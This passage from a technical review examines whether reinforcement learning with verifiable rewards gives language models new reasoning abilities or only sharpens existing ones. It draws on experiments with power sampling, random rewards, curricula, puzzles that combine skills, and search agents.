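The sampler also handled long responses badly. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition doubled to 13%. The experiment divided the 8,192-token limit into 16 blocks, so each block was 512 tokens long instead of 192, and the algorithm made fewer rewrites per token. The AIME result is therefore stronger evidence against this sampler at this budget than against the power distribution itself.

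### Which decisions does training change?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain by using both models to generate a single text. At each step, both models received the text so far. If their most probable next tokens matched, the starting model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, the researchers used the trained model's most probable token.

The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, enough to recover about 90% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). Those tokens also changed the rest of the response. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the starting model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

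The trained model usually began with "Alright", and just forcing the starting model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. This figure is quite uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the starting model's score without a forced opening ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

The later choices contributed more, adding 5.2 points after the same opening. Using the starting model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed gave only 14.7% accuracy, so most of this gain depends on which token the trained model picked.

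Few of these tokens looked like signs of reflection. In 38 successful responses to problems that the starting model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Words that open or pause the reasoning, such as "Wait", made up under 3%. Forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. A small classifier given only the starting model's probabilities could locate most of the points where training had changed the next-token distribution a lot, so the difficulty is in choosing the right token at those points.

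*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, ICLR 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. It compared the next-token distributions of two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of their starting model, at each token of the trained models' own responses to AIME 2024. Over 98% of the distributions had barely changed in the SimpleRL-Zoo version, as had over 83% in the DAPO version, which was trained without a KL penalty and with a looser clipping limit. Supervised training on written solutions changed many more.

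The team also swapped tokens in both directions wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. The table shows how many tokens per response they had to swap to bring one model's AIME 2024 accuracy to about the other's.

| Trained model | Its tokens added to the starting model's responses | Starting model's tokens added to its responses |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38 tokens: 8% → over 25% | 29 tokens: 26% → under 8.3% |
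| DAPO | 280 tokens: 8% → over 44% | 173 tokens: 45% → under 8.5% |

Even where the two models' distributions differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the starting model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL-Zoo. The team concludes that RLVR mostly steers the model towards reasoning already accessible to it.

The conclusion is reasonable for single tokens but harder to extend to whole solutions, because small changes multiply, as they do in the 50-turn task. If the probability of the right token rose from 20% to 80% at each of 38 points, getting all 38 right would become about $8\times10^{22}$ times as likely. The increase is smaller on real problems, because many different responses reach the right answer and the starting model already succeeded in 8% of attempts.

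The swaps show that the gain depends on a small number of decisions, but not that the starting model could make them without a reward. Both experiments ran the trained model at every step to decide which tokens to replace and what to put there, and training with a correctness reward produced those decisions.

One result separates the gain in accuracy from the usual loss of variety. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' combined method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either the starting or the trained Qwen3-4B model alone. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful without all of the loss of variety, although the combined method's lead over the starting model was not statistically significant.

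### Training a model to sharpen itself

Power sampling and RLVR differ in more than the reward, since power sampling changes how the model samples and RLVR changes its parameters. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) removed that difference by using reinforcement learning for both. One version rewarded correct answers. The other used each response's log-probability under the starting model as the reward, so the response most likely under that model scored highest. The starting models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

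The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent. HMMT is a competition for school students, like AIME.

| Test and model | Starting model | Power sampling | Trained to sharpen, best checkpoint | Trained to sharpen, end of training | Trained on correct answers, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 3B | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 3B | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
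| Minerva, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.0 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 4B | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 4B | 27.6 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

Sharpening improved the model at first and then ruined it. Its reward, the log-probability of the response, kept rising throughout training, so the optimiser was working and the problem was the objective. A response's log-probability is a sum of per-token terms that are never positive, so adding a token can never raise it, and the most likely response is often a very short one.

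For example, if the model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 99%, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.7%. A three-token guess with a probability of 50% at each token has a probability of 12.5%, about 19 times as high. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the guess about 130,000 times as likely as the solution.

Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by training on responses of a fixed length, ignoring the token that normally ends a response, and the collapse almost disappeared. At the end of training, sharpening scored 44.5% on MATH-500 with Llama and 60.0% with Qwen2.5. Rewarding correct answers still did better, with 50.6% and 65.8%.

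Talwar and colleagues had the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution: its responses became far too short. The same training worked on the instruction-tuned version, whose response lengths were already more stable, and raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 73.1% to 78.4%. Both teams argue that power sampling avoids this collapse in length because it never gets very close to the power distribution it targets.

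Mittal and colleagues' scores for power sampling are probably too low. With an exponent of 1, the power distribution is the same as the starting model's, so their sampler should score about the same as ordinary sampling. Instead, it scored 47.7% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5, ten points lower, and they don't explain the gap. Even so, power sampling beat the correctness reward on Minerva with Qwen2.5. Beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses and extends them, beat the correctness reward on MATH-500 by 69.2% to 66.9%.

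The best-checkpoint column has the opposite bias. Its scores use some information about correctness, because someone has to check answers to know when to stop training.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and the model's MATH-500 score still rose sharply. (A different team introduced GRPO.) The table shows the gains the paper originally reported.

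| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Answers matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random responses | 21.4 |
| Responses in the right format | 13.8 |

Shao, Li and colleagues propose that random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits because of GRPO's clipping. Without clipping, the updates should cancel on average, as a baseline's contribution does, because good and bad responses have the same expected advantage. Clipping limits how far updates can lower the probability of a very probable token, but not how far they can raise it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, but clipping stops updates from lowering it further once it falls to 0.72. One habit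 that became stronger was writing out code as a way of reasoning, without running it, which rose from 65% to over 90% of responses.

This worked because writing code tended to help that model. With Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models, random rewards often produced no gain.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On a benchmark free of leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the gains from random rewards mostly vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers, which would explain why a model that had seen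 the problems did not score well before this training.

Researchers also disagree about clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. Another proposed explanation is that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They took two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully selected data had begun. Both checkpoints then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later one gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of responses and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier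 one gained 0.6 and 2.9. So memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the quality of the responses, because both checkpoints trained on the same ones.

Individual runs varied widely, so the averages matter here. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. Picking out that run requires checking answers, so its score isn't a gain from random rewards alone.

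In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model had no problems to solve in training, so it probably learned to respond better to that kind of prompt.

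Better formatting may explain part of the original result too. Rewarding the format alone raised the score by 13.8 points, nearly half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies, including one for *Spurious Rewards*. Starting scores can vary a lot. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, Karan and Du report 49.8% and Talwar and colleagues report 39.0%, though the two teams' scores at low temperature agree to within half a point.

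A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math is therefore weak evidence that a reward taught the model anything, unless a control run with random rewards gains much less. The same caution applies to Karan and Du's comparison, which used this model, this test and the *Spurious Rewards* implementation of GRPO. Results on other model families, or on problems written after the model's training, are stronger evidence.

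### What share of the gain needs the reward?

Dividing each method's gain by the gain from rewarding correct answers gives a rough estimate of the fraction achievable without that reward. Subtracting this fraction from one estimates how much the reward adds.

| Method | Model and test | Share of gain matched | Share left for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature (Karan and Du) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 67% | 33% |
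| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 87% | 13% |
| Random rewards (Shao, Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 74% | 26% |
| Power sampling (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 18% | 82% |
| Power sampling (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2022–2025 | 11% | 89% |
| Starting with "Alright" (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2022–2025 | 35% | 65% |
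| Training to sharpen, best checkpoint (Mittal and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME and HMMT | 47% | 53% |

These shares depend heavily on the baseline. If we use low-temperature sampling instead of ordinary sampling as the baseline for Karan and Du's gains, the share left for the reward rises from 13% to 39%. The "Alright" row isn't strictly free of the reward, because that word came from the trained model.

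Majority voting takes the most common of several answers, which concentrates the output without checking whether any of them is correct. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' results, the starting model's most common answer among 16 was right on 20 of the 120 AIME problems, or 16.7%. Majority voting thus achieves 72% of the gain from training, far more than power sampling does, though it uses 16 attempts per problem.

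Voting also helps the trained model, whose most common answer was right on 31 problems. Sharpening a distribution over answers makes the most likely answer more frequent but can't replace it with a different one. Some of the 11 additional problems may reflect chance, since 16 attempts don't always reveal a model's most likely answer, and others may come from finishing more responses within the token limit. On the rest, training changed the model's most likely answer from wrong to right.

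## When does training reach solutions the starting model never sampled?

With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a task that the model fails on every attempt. To train on such tasks, researchers have given credit for partly correct work, started with easier tasks, or shown the model a few worked solutions. Models trained in these ways have gone from no successes in 128 or 256 attempts to solving many of the same problems, and in one case all of them. It is hard to tell whether those solutions were absent from the starting model or just too rare for the test to find, since a model with a success rate of about 1% on a problem could still fail all 256 attempts.

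### An invented puzzle language

The clearest case comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some of the problems adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks, and the factory has to accept some tapes and reject others. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with short programs in a language they invented, so no model could have seen a solution during pretraining. The language's main instructions either remove the first colour from the tape and branch on that colour, or add a colour to the end.

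In the family of puzzles called HAS, the program has to accept the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 742 puzzles for training and another 100 for testing. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Plain GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each.
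2. Starting again, the researchers rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
3. From that point they switched to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
4. The success rate then jumped to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve all of the test puzzles.

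Partial credit lets GRPO compare programs even when none is fully correct. If one of eight programs passes 6 of 10 tests and the other seven each pass 4, GRPO gives them the same advantages as it would if one had succeeded and seven had failed.

Partial credit can also reward a program that doesn't do the task. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejecting is correct, without looking for the sequence. That may be why the score levelled off.

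So the model needed partial credit, in addition to pass/fail rewards, to discover the solution. The partial credit was still a single score for the finished program, with no scores for individual reasoning steps, but it was higher for failed programs that were closer to working. Without it, training made no progress.

### Does a sudden jump mean a sudden discovery?

Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a term for a network that suddenly begins to generalise after a long time without visible progress. They describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. However, a policy gradient would produce much the same curve for a solution that the model was already writing occasionally. Suppose a single parameter controls the success rate $p$ through the logistic formula. The average update to the parameter is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and so is the effect of the parameter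 on $p$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $p$ starts at 0.1%, then 89% of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before $p$ reaches 1%. On a graph, the success rate looks flat for most of the run and then shoots up, although nothing new happens at the bend. A real model is more complicated than this, but the shape of the curve can't show when the solution first appeared.

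The test of the starting model also cannot show that the solution was absent. The model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was below about one in 4,300, with 95% confidence. The successful training used about 420,000 attempts over roughly 550 steps, 33 times as many attempts as the test. The test would probably have missed a solution with a probability of one in 100,000, but 420,000 attempts at that rate would be expected to produce it about four times.

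The distinction matters less in practice here, because a model that fails 12,800 times in a row is useless for the task. Training clearly extended what the model can practically do on HAS.

A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model also showed a long plateau followed by a jump on HAS, as did the 4-billion-parameter model on two other groups of tasks. On one of those groups, performance collapsed when training continued after the jump. Partial credit was not enough on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed them all.

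Sun and colleagues also tried easier puzzles as an alternative to partial credit. The model first trained on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It went on to master HAS after training to write programs that recognise colour patterns, but made little progress on HAS after training to write programs that read the colours as binary numbers and compare them with a threshold. Apparently, a useful intermediate task must share the target task's method as well as have the right difficulty. Since pass/fail was the study's default reward, the successful sequence seems to be the closest it came to reaching HAS from outcome rewards alone, though this required well-chosen easier tasks.

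Setlur and Kumar also found that models trained with dense rewards, which give feedback on partial progress, solved problems that models trained with outcome rewards did not. This result doesn't show whether the starting model could have produced those solutions in a longer search.

### Tasks just beyond the model's ability

Nobody outside a commercial or open-weight model's developer knows exactly what data it was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem needed 2 to 10 operations, such as adding the number of elephants in one part of a zoo to the number in another.

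They then trained copies of the model with GRPO on 200,000 samples, using problems of a different length for each copy: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

On problems with 2–10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. The starting model already solved nearly all of these shorter problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to rise. On longer problems, training could raise pass@128 by as much as 42 points. The reliable way to get such gains was to train on problems with 11–14 operations, which the starting model sometimes solved in 128 attempts. The researchers call this range the *edge of competence* and recommend choosing RL problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within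 many.

This helps explain why Yue and colleagues found so little expansion on standard maths and coding benchmarks. Pretraining covers those subjects heavily, and the starting models already had a high pass@k. If a starting model can already solve 95% of a benchmark's problems, training can increase that share by at most 5 percentage points.

The starting model occasionally solved the 11–14-operation problems. The gains on problems with 15–20 operations are more interesting because the starting model's pass@128 there was close to zero. As in the 50-turn task, a modest improvement at each step could produce these gains. If a model's success rate on each of 18 operations rises from 60% to 80%, its pass@128 rises from 1.3% to 90%.

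Pretraining also limited what RL could transfer to a new setting. In another experiment, pretraining included problems of every length in one setting (zoos, for example), but only two-operation problems in a second. RL then trained on both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the longer reasoning did not transfer to it. At 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, it transferred even to 20-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

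Some of this preparation can come from *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and RL that uses ordinary next-token training on suitable problems. Adding this stage gave 10.8 points more on the hardest problems than spending the same compute on RL alone.

### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to existing models and real competition maths. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted roughly 1,900 training problems 256 times each, to find which it solved easily, rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20–43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the smaller model could solve. The smaller model learned to imitate these solutions, then trained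 with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that it could already solve.

Averaged over the five models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500), pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The table shows how many of the 560 test problems each model failed to solve in 256 attempts.

| Model | Worked solutions used | Unsolved before training | Of these, solved after | Newly unsolved after |
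|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 103 | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60 | 170 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 70 | 161 | 39 | 6 |

In total, the models gained 226 problems and lost 38. Chance can't explain this difference, because an unchanged model would gain about as many problems as it lost between two sets of attempts.

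The cause of the improvement is less clear, because Cai and colleagues did not separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the reinforcement learning. The solutions gave the models information that no outcome reward contains, and Wu and colleagues had already found that supervised training on written solutions expands the set of problems a model can solve. If the solutions caused the improvement, strikingly few were needed.

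The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason at length by distillation, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. A token limit that cut off its answers, or a grader that misread them, could produce scores like that. Part of the gain would then come from learning to finish answers in the expected format. The paper's tables also give inconsistent single-attempt scores, though their pass@256 figures match. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 after the curriculum, one table gives 63.9% and another gives 46.1%.

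With Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on both AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum's advantage was largest with Llama, whose pass@256 on MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR and rose to 88.0% with the curriculum.

### Can training teach a model to combine skills?

A model might know how to do two things without being able to do one after the other. If RL could teach the model to combine them, it could reach solutions that the starting model almost never writes, without learning either skill from scratch.

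In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters or putting brackets around each letter. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model could not guess from the names what they did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It saw the definitions, worked through examples, and then trained on its own correct answers with the definitions removed.

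The researchers then trained copies of this model with GRPO, rewarding only the correct final string. One copy was trained on single functions and another on pairs, such as func_16(func_15(x)). All the tests used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but that had not appeared in the RL training.

| Functions in the test problem | RL on single functions | RL on pairs | Imitating its own correct answers on pairs |
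|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | near 0 | 27% | at most 2.6% |
| 4 | near 0 | about 15% | near 0 |

Training on pairs of functions helped the model with chains of three and four, which it had never trained on. On problems with three functions, the model trained only on single functions mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After training on pairs, it no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying an individual function.

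The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With three numbers, accuracy was 17% before RL, 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. The improvement carried over only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown.

With more attempts per problem, the starting model caught up with the trained model on problems that chained one or two functions, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. On longer chains, it fell further behind as attempts increased. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues see this as evidence that training taught a new skill, and they argue that benchmarks mixing easy and hard problems can hide such gains.

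*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) came to a different conclusion using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. The model first learned to solve single problems with 2–5 steps from written solutions. RL then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next.

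RL didn't improve the model's performance on these chains at all, even though the model could solve the separate problems. When the earlier supervised training also included some chains of two problems, the same RL improved performance substantially. The researchers conclude that RL can extend the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it from scratch, and acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

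The benefit of RL can also depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine facts it had memorised with facts given in the prompt. For example, a prompt might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the chief editor's business partner. The model would have to remember who the partner was and what they did. RL on such questions helped a great deal if the model had first learned both to recall facts and to use facts from the prompt. It didn't generalise well if either skill was missing, and it added almost nothing if the model had first been trained on written answers to the combined questions.

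RL on separate skills usually doesn't teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a study of data-structure tasks, found that RL on individual skills doesn't reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them, although RL on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tested maths, models trained with RL on separate skills often scored above 69% on each one, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

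Sun and colleagues' programming tasks are an exception. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none before training. Their explanation is that a program can combine features by merging pieces of code, whereas a maths problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect two skills. Most of the work is also the same in every problem, since each program has to detect and handle collisions.

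### Why do the results on combining skills differ?

One possible explanation is that RL works when the model already solves some of the combined tasks. Before RL, Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some two-function problems, and most of them when given many attempts, so it had successes to learn from. What it learned from these problems also helped with longer chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL with chains of three to five problems, skipping the easier chains of two.

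Two other studies support this explanation. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. With a supervised warm-up on combined examples, the model reached 40% before RL and about 50% after it, although the direct run had twice the token budget. When the chains used only functions that keep the string's length the same, RL raised the warmed-up model's accuracy from 48% to 61%.

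Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked models to write programs that transform coloured grids. After supervised training on single operations, GRPO produced no successful combinations of those operations. Training on up to 250 worked examples of two-step programs raised pass@64 on two-step programs from 0% to 33.6%. Adding GRPO to training on worked examples raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but it gave no gain at 256 or more attempts and did not help with programs of three or four steps.

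| Experiment | Did the model solve some combined tasks before RL? | Did RL on combined tasks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, with two functions | Yes, including on longer chains |
| Cheng and colleagues, both skills learned | Yes, 24–35% | Yes |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement*, with warm-up | Yes, 40–48% | Yes, to about 50–61% |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement*, direct RL | Correct attempts were rare | Stayed below 3% |
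| Ma and Anand, single operations only | Almost none | No |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with two-part examples | Trained on chains of two | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, without them | Unclear | No |

The last row is hard to interpret because the answer is always one of 11 symbols. A model that guesses at random is right 9% of the time, and a group of eight random guesses has a 53% chance of containing at least one success. GRPO would then have had plenty of rewards, but nearly all of them would have been for lucky guesses. When the answer is a string, a model can hardly ever guess it, so a success is much better evidence that the model applied both functions. This difference might account for part of the disagreement.

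The models also differed in size and in what they had seen before. Yuan and colleagues gave their model no examples of combined functions in the first stage, but Llama had surely read a lot of code in pretraining, where nested function calls are common. The first stage may have hidden this knowledge by training the model to apply one function and stop, and many of its mistakes looked like this. RL would then have restored an ability rather than created one. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' model practised questions that linked two to five facts, first from memory and then from the prompt. It had to learn to combine the two sources, but it already knew how to link facts.

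Worked examples of combined operations also have to require more than one operation. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that "two-step" task with one operation. Ma and Anand found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing about combining operations from examples with such shortcuts. Its pass@64 was at most 0.6%, compared with 18.3% when neither the program nor the examples shown in the prompt allowed a shortcut.

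A direct test would repeat Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment using RL on chains of two, with no worked examples of chains and with answers that are hard to guess. If RL still failed, the case that it needs earlier examples would be much stronger.

None of these experiments shows that a combination was absent from the starting model. With five string functions, no success in 1,024 attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of 0.3% on a given problem. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, had more control because they trained a small model from scratch on chains of rules for rewriting symbols. After RL with only a pass/fail reward, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. But the pretrained model still solved them occasionally, and its pretraining data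 already consisted of chains.

### Can it find a different method?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model can discover a new way to solve a problem, which is different from becoming more reliable over a longer chain. Their symbol arithmetic problems can be solved by two methods. The *forward* method applies the operations in order, which suits problems that give the starting number. The *backward* method starts from the result and undoes the operations one by one, which suits problems that ask for the starting number. One model learned from written solutions that used only the forward method, one from solutions that used only the backward method, and a third from solutions that used both, with the method for each problem chosen at random.

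All three then trained with RL on problems with 6–9 steps. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on new problems of that length.

| Methods learned before RL | Find the result: before → after RL | Find the starting number: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

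The model that could already use both methods learned within about 40 steps which one to use for which problem. The other two improved only with the method they had and never found the other one. On problems that didn't suit their method, they scored little better than chance, both before and after training.

Even here, the missing method may have been rare rather than absent. The models had spent 20 passes through the data imitating one style of solution, which would make any other style very unlikely. Pass@k can't settle the question because it also counts lucky guesses, which would have hidden the occasional success. The researchers would have to search the text of many thousands of attempts for one that worked backwards.

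Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball tasks also included a test of this kind. In some problems, the starting conditions made the ball bounce back and forth in a perfectly regular pattern, and the trained model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues see this as a failure to find a new kind of solution. But a correct simulator should handle regular motion like any other, so the model's programs may have contained errors that the ordinary problems didn't expose.

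## Do the findings hold for agents and for the largest systems?

Few studies have given a trained agent and its starting model many attempts at the same tasks, and their results differ. In one, a search agent solved slightly more questions within 64 attempts than its starting model, but the gain could be due to chance. In another, an office-support agent became far more reliable without solving a wider range of tasks. Most public comparisons of this kind use models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models that now get the most reinforcement learning.

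### Can many short attempts replace a long one?

An agent can use what it learns in one turn to decide what to do in the next. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", it has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. An agent limited to one search can't look up the director. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that no number of one-search attempts can overcome this limit, so results from single-turn maths may not apply to agents.

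That claim is too strong for this question, because an agent can guess. If a guessed nationality is right 5% of the time, 64 attempts include at least one correct guess about 96% of the time. The argument works better when the missing information is hard to guess, such as a booking number or the line on which a test fails.

Even then, it is an argument for longer attempts rather than for training, since the starting model can also search twice. Training would matter more for agents than for maths if the starting model used its extra turns badly. Small improvements at each turn would then compound, as in the 50-turn task.

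On software tasks, many short attempts can partly replace long ones. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) tested a 72-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, both in a fixed workflow, where the model can't choose its own commands, and as an agent. In the workflow, it fixed 73.8% of the bugs at least once in 30 attempts. As an agent, it fixed 74.0% within 10 attempts, so the workflow needed about three times as many attempts to fix a similar share. The agent version had also trained on 5,016 attempts by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the difference.

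Zhai and colleagues introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the environment at most $T$ times. They estimate it by applying the usual pass@k formula to attempts limited to $T$ uses. With $T=0$, the model has no tools and the measure is the usual pass@k. Varying $k$ and $T$ separately distinguishes the effect of more attempts from the effect of longer ones.

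They say that training *expands* a model's capability if the trained model solves a problem that the starting model can't solve in any number of attempts. No training can meet this definition literally, because any softmax model can solve every solvable problem given enough attempts. Their experiment uses a more practical test: whether the trained model solves problems that the starting model fails in all 64 attempts.

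### A search agent with 64 attempts per question

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia articles. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer. They trained the other to imitate example attempts that they had built from the dataset's notes on which passages matter.

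Half the questions needed two searches in sequence, like the one about the film director. The other half asked for a comparison between two things, which the agent could look up independently. A set of maths problems, with no search tool and no training, served as a control. Each model made 64 attempts per test problem and could search up to five times in each attempt at a HotPotQA question. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

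| Test (100 problems each) | Starting model | Trained by imitation | Trained with GRPO | Gained with GRPO | Lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-step questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks that need several dependent steps. They call the expansion substantial on two-step questions and small on comparison questions, but the agent gained five problems and lost one on each type.

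Six changed problems is also a very small sample. If training had made no difference, each would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Adding the comparison questions gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that training on search questions helped with search questions generally, but it is weakened by the fact that the decision to combine the two sets came after the results were known. It also doesn't support the claim that two-step questions are special.

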